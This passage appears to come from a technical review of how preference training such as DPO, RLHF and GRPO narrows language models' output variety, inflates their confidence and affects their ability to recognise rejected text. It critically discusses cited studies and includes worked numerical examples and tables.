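Among equally good answers, training therefore raises the reference probabilities to a power greater than 1. With $\alpha = 0.2$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the power is 3, and probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 become 0.78, 0.17 and 0.05. The effective number of options falls from 2.8 to 1.9.

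The researchers tested for this bias on 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated correctness and overall helpfulness separately. The two answers in each pair had equal correctness ratings. The answer with the higher per-token probability under a base model tended to get the higher helpfulness rating, with an estimated $\alpha$ of 0.57 using Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 using GLM 4.5. Being one standard deviation higher in typicality raised an answer's odds of getting the higher helpfulness rating by 42% to 47%.

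However, the more typical of two equally correct answers may also have been clearer or better organised, in which case raters were rewarding a real merit. In a second check, five base models gave the preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one in 52% to 62% of pairs across four datasets, but this check did not control for quality at all. GPT-4 had labelled one of the four datasets, so a bias toward typical answers could come from models as well as people.

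The effect is also easy to overstate, because the estimates of $\alpha$ apply to the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. For answers of 100 tokens, 0.57 per token corresponds to 0.0057 for the whole answer, so the power at $\beta = 0.1$ is 1.06, not 6.7. This is still enough to matter for long answers. If one answer's log-probability is 20 higher than another's, a power of 1.06 multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by about three. At $\beta = 0.01$ the power is 1.57, and the ratio is multiplied by nearly 90,000.

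Typicality bias also affects the optimum of training rather than how any particular response is pushed down. It would make a model's output less varied even if the rejected responses in the data started out at least as likely as the preferred ones.

### Variety after each stage of training

Olmo 3 is useful for locating the loss because its developers released the model after every stage. Karouzos and colleagues tested 13 versions with 7 billion parameters on 15 tasks, including summaries, code, mathematics, stories and contested questions of value. They sampled 16 answers per prompt from each version. The table gives embedding variety as a share of the base model's, averaged over the tasks:

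| Line of models | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Instruct | 62% | 39% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | 93% |

SFT, which uses no rejected responses, removed most of the Think models' variety. In this stage they learned from about 2.3 million reasoning traces written by just two other models. The researchers compared only the final answers, not the reasoning. The Instruct models start from the Think model after SFT, so their second round of SFT, on data from more sources, restored variety. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) also found that SFT can leave a model less or more varied than the data it is meant to imitate.

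DPO removed 37% of the Instruct model's remaining variety, but only about 11% of the Think model's. Squeezing is a plausible cause because the rejected responses in DPO's training pairs came largely from a weaker model, but it should be stronger in a model whose predictions are already concentrated, and here the more varied Instruct model lost more. On three mathematics and coding tasks, DPO made the Think model slightly more varied. The comparison is imperfect because the two models were trained on somewhat different pairs and the Think model had less variety to lose.

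Karouzos and colleagues suggest that when a model's output varies little, the preferred and rejected responses are both close to its most likely answer, so the gradients are small. This is doubtful, because other models wrote many of the responses and DPO's weight on a pair starts at the same value for every model. The DPO stage pushes preferred responses up as well as rejected ones down, so the table shows how much variety was lost at that stage, but not how much of the loss came from the downward push.

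The RL-Zero models skipped SFT and DPO and were trained only with a version of GRPO without a KL penalty. Their 93% is weak evidence that pushing down a model's own wrong answers doesn't reduce variety, because training had not changed these models much. They answered 50% to 61% of GSM8K problems correctly on the first attempt, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for the final Think model.

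The drop is larger in a second open model family, Tulu 3, built on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. *Verbalized Sampling* reports a variety score of 22.5% for the base model and 5.3% after DPO. SFT and DPO both contributed to the drop.

### Whether a different prompt brings the variety back

Zhang and colleagues' method, verbalized sampling, can recover some of the lost variety by prompting the model for several answers at once, each with a probability. With this method, the same Tulu model scored about 15% for variety after DPO, two thirds of the base model's score.

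Most of the gain seems to come from asking for a list, since a model can see its earlier answers and avoid repeating them. The table gives average variety scores for several commercial and open models, with 30 answers to each of 100 prompts per task:

| Request | Poems | Stories | Jokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer at a time | 11.4% | 22.2% | 30.0% |
| Five answers | 18.3% | 29.6% | 58.8% |
| Five answers with probabilities | 21.9% | 34.7% | 62.5% |

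Asking for probabilities too helped in all three tasks, but less than asking for five answers did. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found no consistent benefit from asking for probabilities. When GPT-4o gave up to 50 answers to simple questions, it covered 90% of the possible answers with a plain request for many answers and 84% when the request also asked for probabilities. Llama 8B's coverage rose by one percentage point when probabilities were requested.

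Karouzos and colleagues conclude that changes at inference time alone cannot restore the lost variety. They base this on one intervention, stopping the Think models from reasoning before they answered. Accuracy fell by up to 32% and variety did not recover. This rules out the reasoning format as the cause, but it is little evidence about whether other prompts could restore variety.

### Similar answers from different models

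In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests taken from real conversations and sampled 50 answers to each request from each model. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from two different models had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. Two of the Qwen models wrote exactly the same motto for a social media page.

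For comparison, answers to unrelated prompts had a similarity of 0.1 to 0.2. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue that any two sensible answers to the same prompt will be far more similar than that, because they share a topic and a format. Using the original study's answers from 43 models, they measured the similarity of pairs that responded to the same prompt with different ideas. The median was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of these pairs exceeded 0.8. In the original study, 61% of pairs exceeded 0.8, even under a sampling method meant to increase variety. That is two to three times the rate for pairs with different ideas, a real difference but much smaller than the comparison with unrelated prompts implied.

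Jiang and colleagues' best-known example is a request for a metaphor about time, which they say produced two visible groups of answers, one about rivers and one about weavers. When Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label the metaphors, 90% of the original answers contained a river and 3% contained anything related to weaving, so the answers were concentrated on one idea, with many rare alternatives. Time was also among the least varied of the 12 topics they tried. Rewording the prompt reduced the most common idea's share of the answers they could classify from 48% to about 35%, but the effective number of ideas did not rise significantly.

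Neither group has a human baseline. The river is one of the oldest metaphors for time, so a thousand people might choose it nearly as often as models do. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers but suspected that language models had written most of them.

These studies reveal little about the effect of the downward push, because they do not compare the models with their own base versions. Jiang and colleagues do not settle why the models resemble one another, but mention training data, alignment and contamination with other models' output as possible causes. Squeezing would concentrate each model's probability on its own most likely response, so it could make models resemble one another only if those responses were already alike. Shared training data, or raters' shared preference for typical text, would explain the resemblance more directly.

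### How much of the lost variety was worth keeping

A model that makes many different mistakes is more varied than one that always gives the right answer. Lake and colleagues (2025), among others, regard much of the lost variety as quality control. Karouzos and colleagues tested this idea on tasks with checkable answers by measuring variety among all 16 answers and separately among the correct ones.

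The share of the lost variety that was also missing among correct answers differed by task. It was 83% on IFEval, which tests whether models follow formatting instructions, 57% to 64% on mathematics, 38% on the MBPP coding problems and less than 10% on HumanEval, another coding test. But the HumanEval figure depends on how variety is measured. When the researchers compared the structure of the programs instead of their embeddings, the Think model's correct solutions were noticeably more alike than the base model's.

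When a model's correct answers become less varied, the model gains less from voting, in which a system samples many answers and takes the most common one. Two versions of Olmo 3 had the same accuracy of about 49% on algebra problems, but one had twice as much variety among its correct answers. Voting raised that version's accuracy by 15% and the other's by 7%. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, voting made every model worse, because the most frequent answer was often the misconception.

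Stories have no correct answer to check. Judges preferred the trained models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time, while the effective number of distinct stories fell from 6.9 to about 2.6. Some of the base model's variety was probably incoherence, but the study's results cannot show how much.

Disagreement among raters raises the same problem. Raters disagree on 37% of the pairs in the Anthropic-HH data, and Slocum and colleagues note that much of this may be random error. If the disagreement is random, magnifying the majority's choice removes noise, as a vote would, but if it reflects different values, a minority's view is lost. The objective doesn't distinguish between the two cases. In the Think models, variety fell by 78% on PRISM, and because PRISM is a set of conversations about contested values, this is more worrying than an equal fall on arithmetic.

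### Training methods that preserve variety

Slocum and colleagues split the KL penalty into its two parts. One rewards entropy, which keeps the output varied, and the other penalizes responses that the reference model finds unlikely. Standard RLHF gives both the weight $\beta$. Their method, Soft Preference Learning, gives entropy its own weight $\eta$, and its DPO-style loss is

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\eta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right).$$

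At the optimum, each response's probability is proportional to its probability under DPO raised to the power $\beta/\eta$. If DPO has sharpened the probabilities of three responses to 0.78, 0.17 and 0.05, setting $\eta$ to twice $\beta$ gives 0.58, 0.27 and 0.15. Setting it to three times $\beta$ returns them to 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

Soft Preference Learning was compared with DPO on Mistral-7B. Raising the sampling temperature is the simple way to get more variety from a DPO model, because it makes the next-token probabilities more even, but the output soon becomes nonsense. Soft Preference Learning gave a better balance of variety and quality on all nine combinations of measures tested. On the hardest GSM8K problems, with 128 attempts at each, it beat DPO by 10% and DPO with a raised temperature by 4%. DPO did best on easy and medium problems, where one good attempt is usually enough.

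The experiment does not separate the effect of the objective from the effect of the downward push. When the two responses are equally likely under the reference model, the new loss is the same as DPO with a larger $\beta$. Doubling $\eta$ halves the margin needed to reach a given loss, so training also pushes the rejected response down less.

GX-Chen and colleagues change the reward instead. Their method, MARA, picks out the answers in a batch whose reward is above a threshold and takes the one with the highest reference probability as an anchor. Every other good answer $y$ then receives the anchor's reward plus

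$$\beta\big(\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{anchor}) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\big).$$

This cancels the anchor's initial advantage in probability. If the anchor starts out 15 times as likely as another correct answer, the other answer's bonus at $\beta = 0.1$ is 0.27, and the two are equally likely at the optimum. GX-Chen and colleagues report that the method improves the quality and variety of outputs from language models and from models that generate chemical structures. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* proposes dividing each outcome's reward by its current probability, so that the final probabilities are proportional to the rewards and equally good outcomes become equally likely.

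Other methods work by choosing the training data. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes DivPO, which selects responses that are good but rare, and Spectrum Tuning, which trains on a range of valid outputs for each task. CRPO rewards novelty and surprise along with usefulness, and another method gives unusual answers more weight in the loss.

Rewarding rarity makes errors in the reward more harmful. Under MARA, a bad answer that wrongly passes the threshold gets a larger bonus the less likely it is under the reference model. If its log-probability is 100 below the anchor's, which is possible for a long answer, the bonus at $\beta = 0.1$ is 10, far more than the reward of 1 for a correct solution. This risk is small for mathematics problems, because a program can check the answers reliably. For stories and opinions, where variety matters most, the threshold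 depends on a reward model that may have learned the raters' preference for familiar responses.

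## Does it make the model's confidence less reliable?

If training concentrates probability on one answer, the model becomes more confident in that answer, whether or not its accuracy improves. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct.

The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort answers into bins by confidence, take the difference between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average these differences, weighting each bin by its number of answers. For example, with 100 answers:

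| Answers in the bin | Average confidence | Correct | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 55% | 10 (50%) | 5 points |
| 30 | 75% | 18 (60%) | 15 points |
| 50 | 95% | 40 (80%) | 15 points |

The ECE is 0.2 × 5 + 0.3 × 15 + 0.5 × 15 = 13 points, or 0.13. Because the model is overconfident in every bin, this equals its average confidence of 81% minus its overall accuracy of 68%. The ECE can therefore fall if accuracy rises while confidence stays the same. If the model got 75% right and was still overconfident in every bin, its ECE would be 0.06.

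A low ECE also doesn't guarantee that confidence is informative. If a model gave all 100 answers a confidence of 68% and 68 were correct, its ECE would be zero, but its confidence wouldn't help anyone find the 32 wrong answers. Many studies therefore report the AUROC, the chance that a random correct answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means every correct answer has higher confidence than every wrong one.

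Researchers measure a model's confidence in several ways. On a multiple-choice question, they can compare the probabilities of the letters A to D. For open questions, *Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026) asks the model whether its own answer is correct and compares the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". Researchers can also sample many answers and measure how often they agree. If 35 of 50 answers name Paris, in any wording, the confidence is 70%. Finally, they can ask the model to state its confidence as a number. Preference training can make high numbers more likely, just as it can with any other text.

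### How a wider margin inflates confidence

Suppose a model gives its favoured option in a two-option question a probability of 80%, or odds of 4 to 1, and is right on 80% of such questions. If training causes the sharpening described earlier and multiplies the log-odds by 2.5, the odds become $4^{2.5}$, or 32 to 1, and the confidence rises to 97%. The model still favours the same option, so its accuracy stays at 80%, but the ECE on these questions rises from zero to 0.17.

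Dividing the logits by 2.5 restores the original 80%. This correction, called temperature scaling, requires only enough labelled questions to find the best divisor. However, dividing every logit by the same positive number never changes which option ranks highest. If training turns a 60–40 split in favour of the right answer into 30–70, a higher temperature can bring the wrong answer's probability down towards 50%, but the wrong answer will still lead. A single temperature also cannot fully correct a model whose log-odds grew by different factors on different questions.

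Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, attribute the observation that RLHF makes models overconfident to Kadavath and colleagues (2022) and OpenAI (2023). Kadavath and colleagues ran a quick experiment on an RLHF model and found that it was very poorly calibrated on three evaluations, but that a temperature of 2.5 largely fixed the calibration on all three. They warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might damage calibration in ways that changing the temperature could not fix.

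OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares GPT-4's probabilities for the letters A to D with its accuracy on part of MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. The model was highly calibrated after pre-training and much less calibrated after post-training. Post-training covers everything done to the model after pre-training, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of preference training.

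### Base models and their descendants

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, ran more than 650 evaluations on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They sampled 50 answers to each mathematics or trivia question, used a stronger model or simple text matching to group answers with the same meaning, and took the largest group's share as the confidence. When base models answered directly, in a word or a sentence, nearly all of them were well calibrated, including some with fewer than a billion parameters. Many post-trained models were miscalibrated, usually through overconfidence.

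They compared the base version of Mistral-7B with a version after SFT and a version after both SFT and DPO. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, while the other two were better calibrated. For that model, the problem arose in the DPO stage, but that stage includes the upward push as well as the downward one, so the comparison doesn't separate their effects.

Their explanation starts from the loss used in pre-training and SFT. Suppose a model is 70% confident on a group of two-option questions and right on 60% of them. Its average loss is 0.696, and lowering its confidence to 60% would reduce it to 0.673. Training that minimizes the loss should find such an improvement if it is easy to learn. The DPO loss doesn't correct overconfidence in this way, because it keeps falling as the margin grows. Xie and colleagues add that the probabilities DPO fits to data are the probabilities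 that a judge prefers one response to another. A model could predict those preferences perfectly and still be badly calibrated about facts.

The theory gives no reason to expect calibration after DPO or reinforcement learning, but it does not imply that either must destroy calibration. Calibration can also suffer without preference training. Base models became underconfident when they reasoned step by step about mathematics problems. On grade-school problems, their most common answer was almost always right, but it made up a smaller share of the samples than that accuracy warranted.

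### The same data, three kinds of training

Xie and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on the same data with SFT, GRPO and DPO, for 1,600 steps each. The averages below cover seven sets of questions, with confidence taken from answer probabilities or from the model's Yes/No judgment of its own answer:

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
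| SFT | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

These figures show little degradation in the reliability of confidence, although Xie and colleagues conclude that GRPO and DPO degrade it. The ECE fell under both methods, and higher accuracy can account for most of the fall. The AUROC fell under DPO, but almost entirely because of GSM8K, where it dropped from 0.773 to 0.629. Averaged over the other six sets, it was 0.812 before DPO and 0.811 after.

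The starting model had already gone through reinforcement learning, so the experiment tests what more training does to a model that is already overconfident. On trivia questions, about 69% of its confidence values were above 0.9, although it answered only 54% of the questions correctly. Only about 6% of the values were between 0.1 and 0.9, compared with about 82% after SFT. But the SFT data included correct judgments of the model's own answers, so this training taught confidence directly and does not show what ordinary SFT would do.

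*Forward versus Backward* (2026) reports a clearer loss after DPO. When asked to check its work, the original model flagged 67.8% of its own errors, while two DPO-trained versions flagged 44.7% and 46.3%. DPO also raised accuracy, so the remaining errors may have been harder to spot. The drop may therefore overstate how much DPO weakened the model's ability to check itself.

### Rewards for sounding sure

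Stated confidence can also rise because the reward favours it. Leng and colleagues took answers from RewardBench, a set of paired responses for testing reward models, and made two copies of each, one with a random high confidence score (7 to 10) and one with a random low score (0 to 3). The reward models consistently gave a higher reward to the high-confidence copy, even when the answer was the rejected one in its original pair. A model trained with DPO had the same bias in its implicit reward.

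They also compared stated confidence before and after preference training, using one model trained with PPO and another with DPO. On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, both models' confidence scores moved towards the top of the scale.

To test whether the reward caused this, Leng and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B with PPO in several ways. In one version, a quarter of the single-turn prompts asked for a confidence score, but the reward model was the ordinary one. PPO-M uses a reward model retrained to favour high confidence on preferred answers and low confidence on rejected ones. PPO-C keeps the ordinary reward model but removes the stated confidence $s$ before scoring the answer, and then adjusts the resulting reward $\hat r$ to

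$$\hat r + 2(\hat r - \bar r)(s - 0.5),$$

where $\bar r$ is a running average of recent rewards. An answer one point above average gains 0.8 if the model states 90% confidence, and an answer one point below average loses 0.8. The results on CommonsenseQA, with direct answers, were:

| Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 71.8% | 0.208 | 0.589 |
| PPO | 76.4% | 0.173 | 0.582 |
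| PPO with confidence prompts | 77.5% | 0.222 | 0.511 |
| PPO-M | 77.1% | 0.121 | 0.557 |
| PPO-C | 77.0% | 0.046 | 0.584 |

When the model was trained with confidence prompts and the ordinary reward model, its stated confidence was nearly always close to the maximum. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was higher than under plain PPO on five of the six question sets. This is good evidence that a biased reward can make a model overstate its confidence.

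Llama-3-8B's ECE was lower after plain PPO than after SFT in 9 of the 12 combinations of question set and prompting style, partly because accuracy rose. This makes the case against PPO weaker than Leng and colleagues suggest when they write that it made calibration worse. PPO-C's improvement is also limited, since its AUROC on CommonsenseQA is no better than SFT's. The model became less confident overall without getting much better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

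### Confidence under GRPO

Confidence can rise even when a program checks the answers and there is no judge who could favour confident wording. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics with GRPO. On problems from the 2024 AIME competition, the model's average confidence, computed from its token probabilities, rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, while its accuracy rose from 27.5% to 42.5%. Their formula multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens in an answer. A value of 0.88 is implausibly high for a complete worked solution, so the figure may cover only part of the text.

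The average expected calibration error (ECE) over five mathematics benchmarks nevertheless fell from 0.311 to 0.248, because accuracy rose by 11 points. To separate overconfidence from this effect, Ma and colleagues also computed the error using only bins where confidence exceeds accuracy, and it rose from 0.312 to 0.362. Both values are larger than the corresponding ECE, which should be impossible under their formula, so they presumably averaged over only the answers in those bins.

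By contrast, the confidence that the same model stated in words became better calibrated. Its ECE fell from 0.435 to 0.372, and its overconfidence fell from 0.426 to 0.363. But its AUROC dropped from 0.609 to 0.532, so after GRPO the stated confidence barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

If a reward depends only on correctness, a model earns the most by putting all its probability on correct responses, whether one or several. When those responses all lead to the same final answer, the model's confidence in that answer is 100%. The model becomes overconfident if this certainty carries over to new questions that it cannot answer as well. Ma and colleagues argue that overconfidence is built into such a reward, but they go too far in claiming that the best possible model puts all its probability on a single correct response.

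### Is the downward push responsible?

The squeezing effect could explain how training on rejected responses makes a model overconfident. In the earlier four-option example, one training step that pushed down an option with a probability of 1% raised the most likely option from 60% to 69%. If the model was calibrated before that step, the extra nine points are overconfidence, because pushing down an unlikely option provided no new evidence for the most likely one. Ren argues that squeezing intensifies late in DPO, as the rejected responses become increasingly unlikely.

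Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, come closest to linking miscalibration to preference pairs. They propose that what they call preference collapse, the exaggeration of majority preferences described earlier, carries over to multiple-choice questions, where the model puts nearly all its probability on one letter, whether or not that answer is correct.

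The proposal fits the overconfidence they observed, but they did not test it by varying the pairs or the size of the margin. It also concerns the gap between two responses, which can widen even if the rejected response's probability doesn't fall. These studies show that overconfidence can follow preference training, but none compared calibration with and without lowering the probability of rejected responses, so they don't show that this lowering causes the overconfidence.

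For reinforcement learning, the existing evidence suggests that the upward push is more likely than the downward push to make confidence less reliable. Zhu and colleagues found that the upward push reduced entropy, while the downward push largely preserved it. They did not measure calibration, but a model whose predictions stay spread out has less room to become overconfident.

### Restoring calibration

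Xiao and colleagues tested temperature scaling and a short round of further SFT on four models. Three had gone through DPO, and they classify the fourth, Vicuna-7B, as an RLHF model. They chose all four because of their poor calibration, so the figures do not indicate how common the problem is. The SFT used 3,000 multiple-choice questions with their correct letters. The table gives the ECE on 2,000 other questions from the same sources:

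| Model | Before correction | Temperature scaling | Further SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B | 0.195 | 0.113 | 0.024 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.142 | 0.060 | 0.038 |
| Olmo 2-7B | 0.156 | 0.067 | 0.054 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.201 | 0.080 | 0.065 |

Further SFT gave the best calibration in every case and also raised accuracy by one to four points. On science questions from a different source, though, it did better than temperature scaling for Olmo 2 and Mistral but slightly worse for the other two models. More SFT does not always improve calibration. A model also trained to predict the text of the questions, without a term to control the ECE, reached 90% accuracy but was poorly calibrated.

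Temperature scaling can fail badly at correcting stated confidence. For example, in *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026), GPT-5-mini rated emotion in short texts with an ECE of 0.624. Temperature scaling reduced this only to 0.351, while Platt scaling, fitted to 1,000 labelled examples, reduced it to 0.005. Platt scaling multiplies the log-odds by one number and adds another. Temperature scaling only multiplies them, so it can't turn a stated confidence of 80% into one below 50%, even if the model is right only 20% of the time. *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) instead uses the pre-trained model to correct the post-trained model's confidence, also without changing the post-trained model's weights.

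Reinforcement learning can also reward accurate confidence directly. In a method called RLCR, as *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes it, the reward for an answer is

$$z - (c - z)^2,$$

where $z$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $c$ is the stated confidence. A model that is right 70% of the time earns 0.49 on average if it states 70%, but only 0.40 if it always claims certainty. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) compared several rewards on small Qwen and Gemma models. In a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, rewarding only correctness led to overconfidence, while a reward with a squared penalty of this kind produced good calibration.

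Ma and colleagues argue that a combined reward sets two goals against each other. In an overconfident model, correct answers tend to be the more confident ones, so a push towards correct answers also raises confidence, while the calibration term pushes it down. Their method, DCPO, separates the two. Correctness determines the push on the reasoning and the answer, and calibration determines the push on the confidence statement alone. The target for the stated confidence lies between the answer's own correctness and the success rate of its group of samples. These are averages over the same five mathematics benchmarks, with every model stating its confidence:

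| Training | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.4% | 0.435 |
| GRPO | 57.4% | 0.372 |
| RLCR | 56.5% | 0.139 |
| DCPO | 60.8% | 0.128 |

Ma and colleagues stress that RLCR lowers accuracy, but it scores less than one point below GRPO when GRPO's model must also state its confidence. Without that requirement, GRPO reached 60.4%. DCPO avoided the loss in accuracy and was slightly better calibrated than RLCR.

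DPO can serve the same purpose with suitable pairs. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) uses a model's own answer as the rejected response. To create the preferred response, another model corrects the answer's confidence scores and the reasoning behind them, but leaves the factual claims unchanged. Training then mainly lowers the probability of misplaced confidence, such as a high score attached to a false claim.

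## Can the model still recognise what it was trained not to produce?

A language model that moderates comments, grades other models' answers or checks its own work has to recognise bad text without writing any. Preference training could weaken this ability, because it makes the model less likely to produce such text. Researchers have tested recognition in three ways, which can give different results for the same model.

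Suppose the bad text is an insulting reply to a customer. A ranking test checks whether the model gives the insult a lower probability than a polite reply. A labelling test shows the model the reply and asks it whether the reply is insulting. A test of internal states trains a simple classifier, called a probe, to separate insulting from polite replies using only the numbers the model computes internally. DPO directly changes the probabilities that the ranking test compares, while any effect on labelling or internal states is a by-product.

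### Ranking by probability

In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) used the ranking test to measure how often preference-trained models of the time, including Llama 2 Chat and Zephyr, gave the preferred response in a pair a higher probability than the rejected one. On AlpacaFarm, four models with 7 billion parameters got 40% to 42% of pairs right, worse than guessing. Length explains part of this, because preferred responses are usually longer and every extra token lowers a response's probability. After a correction for length, the scores were 53% to 54%.

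The reference model's starting point is a bigger obstacle. Let $c$ be the rejected response's lead in log-probability before training. The trained model ranks the pair correctly only if the margin has grown to at least $c$, which means that the loss for the pair must satisfy

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} \le -\log\sigma(\beta c).$$

An earlier example, with $\beta = 0.1$, had a lead of 15 and a margin of 5. These log-probabilities fit it:

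| | Preferred response | Rejected response | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | −120 | −105 | 0 | 0.69 |
| After DPO | −140 | −130 | 5 | 0.47 |

Training has made the rejected response 72 billion times less likely, but the model still ranks it first because the preferred response's probability has fallen almost as much. The loss would have to drop to 0.20 to reverse the order, or to 0.007 if the rejected response had started with a lead of 50.

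Even a perfectly trained model would get some pairs wrong. If 80% of judges prefer one response, the ideal margin at $\beta = 0.1$ is 13.9, as shown earlier, which is too small to overcome a lead of 15 for the other response. Real models also fell well short of this ideal. Chen and colleagues estimated that perfect training would have given the four models length-corrected scores of 73% to 98%, taking the median over a range of values for $\beta$. They also trained Pythia-2.8B with DPO on Anthropic-HH. When the loss on held-out data reached its minimum, the model had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs it had ranked wrongly at first. DPO had mostly widened the margin on pairs the model already ranked correctly.

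However, a poor ranking is weak evidence of poor recognition. Log-probability depends on a response's length, vocabulary and subject as well as its quality, so a model may give a familiar insult a higher probability than an unusual compliment without confusing the two. The sign of the margin is a better measure of what the model learned from DPO, because the margin cancels out the starting lead. In the example, the margin is positive.

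### Rewording the responses

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, used this second measure to test whether a preference carries over to responses outside the training data. They compared the implicit reward of DPO-trained models with the scores that standard reward models compute from their internal state after the last token. Both kinds of model started from the same language models and were trained on the same pairs. The implicit reward depended much more on the exact words than the standard models' scores did.

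A one-token example shows why. Suppose training prefers Yes over No, raising the logit of Yes by 1 and lowering that of No by 1:

| Answer | Before | After | Change in log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes (preferred) | 0.40 | 0.70 | +0.55 |
| Sure | 0.30 | 0.19 | −0.45 |
| No (rejected) | 0.20 | 0.05 | −1.45 |
| Never | 0.10 | 0.06 | −0.45 |

"Sure" means the same as "Yes", and "Never" is close to "No", but the log-probabilities of "Sure" and "Never" fall by the same amount, so the two get the same implicit reward. Razin and colleagues prove that this holds for any two one-token answers missing from the training data, as long as training leaves the hidden embeddings fixed. A standard reward model can do better in the same setting, because its score for "Sure" rises if the model's internal state after "Sure" resembles the one after "Yes".

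With longer responses, the result can be worse than a tie. The change in a new response's implicit reward is a sum like the one behind the CHES score, but it compares the new response with a training response. If the new response has token $a$ in its position and the training response has token $b$, the coefficient on the inner product of their hidden embeddings is

$$\mathbb{1}[a=b] - \pi(a\mid c_b) - \pi(b\mid c_a) + \sum_z \pi(z\mid c_a)\,\pi(z\mid c_b),$$

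where $c_a$ and $c_b$ are the contexts in which the two tokens appear. Terms for the preferred response count positively and terms for the rejected response negatively.

Suppose that in both contexts the model gives "Yes" and "Certainly" a probability of 0.4 each and a third word 0.2. The coefficient is +0.56 if both responses use "Yes", but −0.44 if one uses "Yes" and the other "Certainly". Raising the probability of one way of agreeing can therefore lower the reward of another, and lowering the probability of one way of disagreeing can raise the reward of another.

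The researchers tested this on four small models, using prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement. They wrote four agreeing responses for training to prefer and four disagreeing ones for it to reject. After training, the implicit reward ranked these eight responses correctly every time, even with new prompts. On reworded versions it was right only 2% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, so training had taught the models to score the reworded responses backwards. Standard reward models ranked all the reworded responses correctly.

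This is an extreme case, because the models saw the same eight responses again and again. On UltraFeedback, which has far more varied responses, the difference was much smaller. The table gives average accuracy for six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters:

| Test responses | Implicit reward | Standard reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Same source as the training data | 64.6% | 75.2% |
| Reworded or translated | 60.2% | 66.5% |
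| Mathematics and code | 72.0% | 62.1% |

Rewording lowered the standard reward models' accuracy by 8.7 points and the implicit reward's by 4.4, though the standard models were still more accurate on the reworded text. So these figures do not show that rewording harms the implicit reward more than it harms standard reward models. Ren and Sutherland's results for rephrased responses, described earlier, also suggest that DPO teaches more than exact wording.

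In another experiment, a model learned to recognise correct answers but not to write them. Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-1B on graphs (networks of points and connections). Each preferred response was a Hamiltonian cycle, a route that visits every point once and returns to the start, and each rejected response was a route that fails to do this. The implicit reward was higher for the correct route in 99.3% of test pairs, but the model never produced a correct route.

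The DPO loss allows this because it depends only on relative changes. The total probability of correct answers need not grow by more than a factor of $\exp(\delta/\beta)$ to separate them from incorrect answers by a reward difference of $\delta$. This factor is about 22,000 when $\delta = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$. If correct answers start with a total probability of $10^{-20}$, they can end near $2\times10^{-16}$, and the model will still almost never write one.

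### Asking the model directly

The clearest labelling test is to have a model label the same texts just before and after preference training, but few studies do this. For toxicity and hate speech, the closest studies compare models that differ in more than preference training, or measure refusals instead of labels.

The studies of confidence described earlier give more direct but mixed evidence about errors in a model's own answers. *Forward versus Backward* found that a model flagged fewer of its own errors after DPO, while Xie and colleagues saw little change on most sets of questions.

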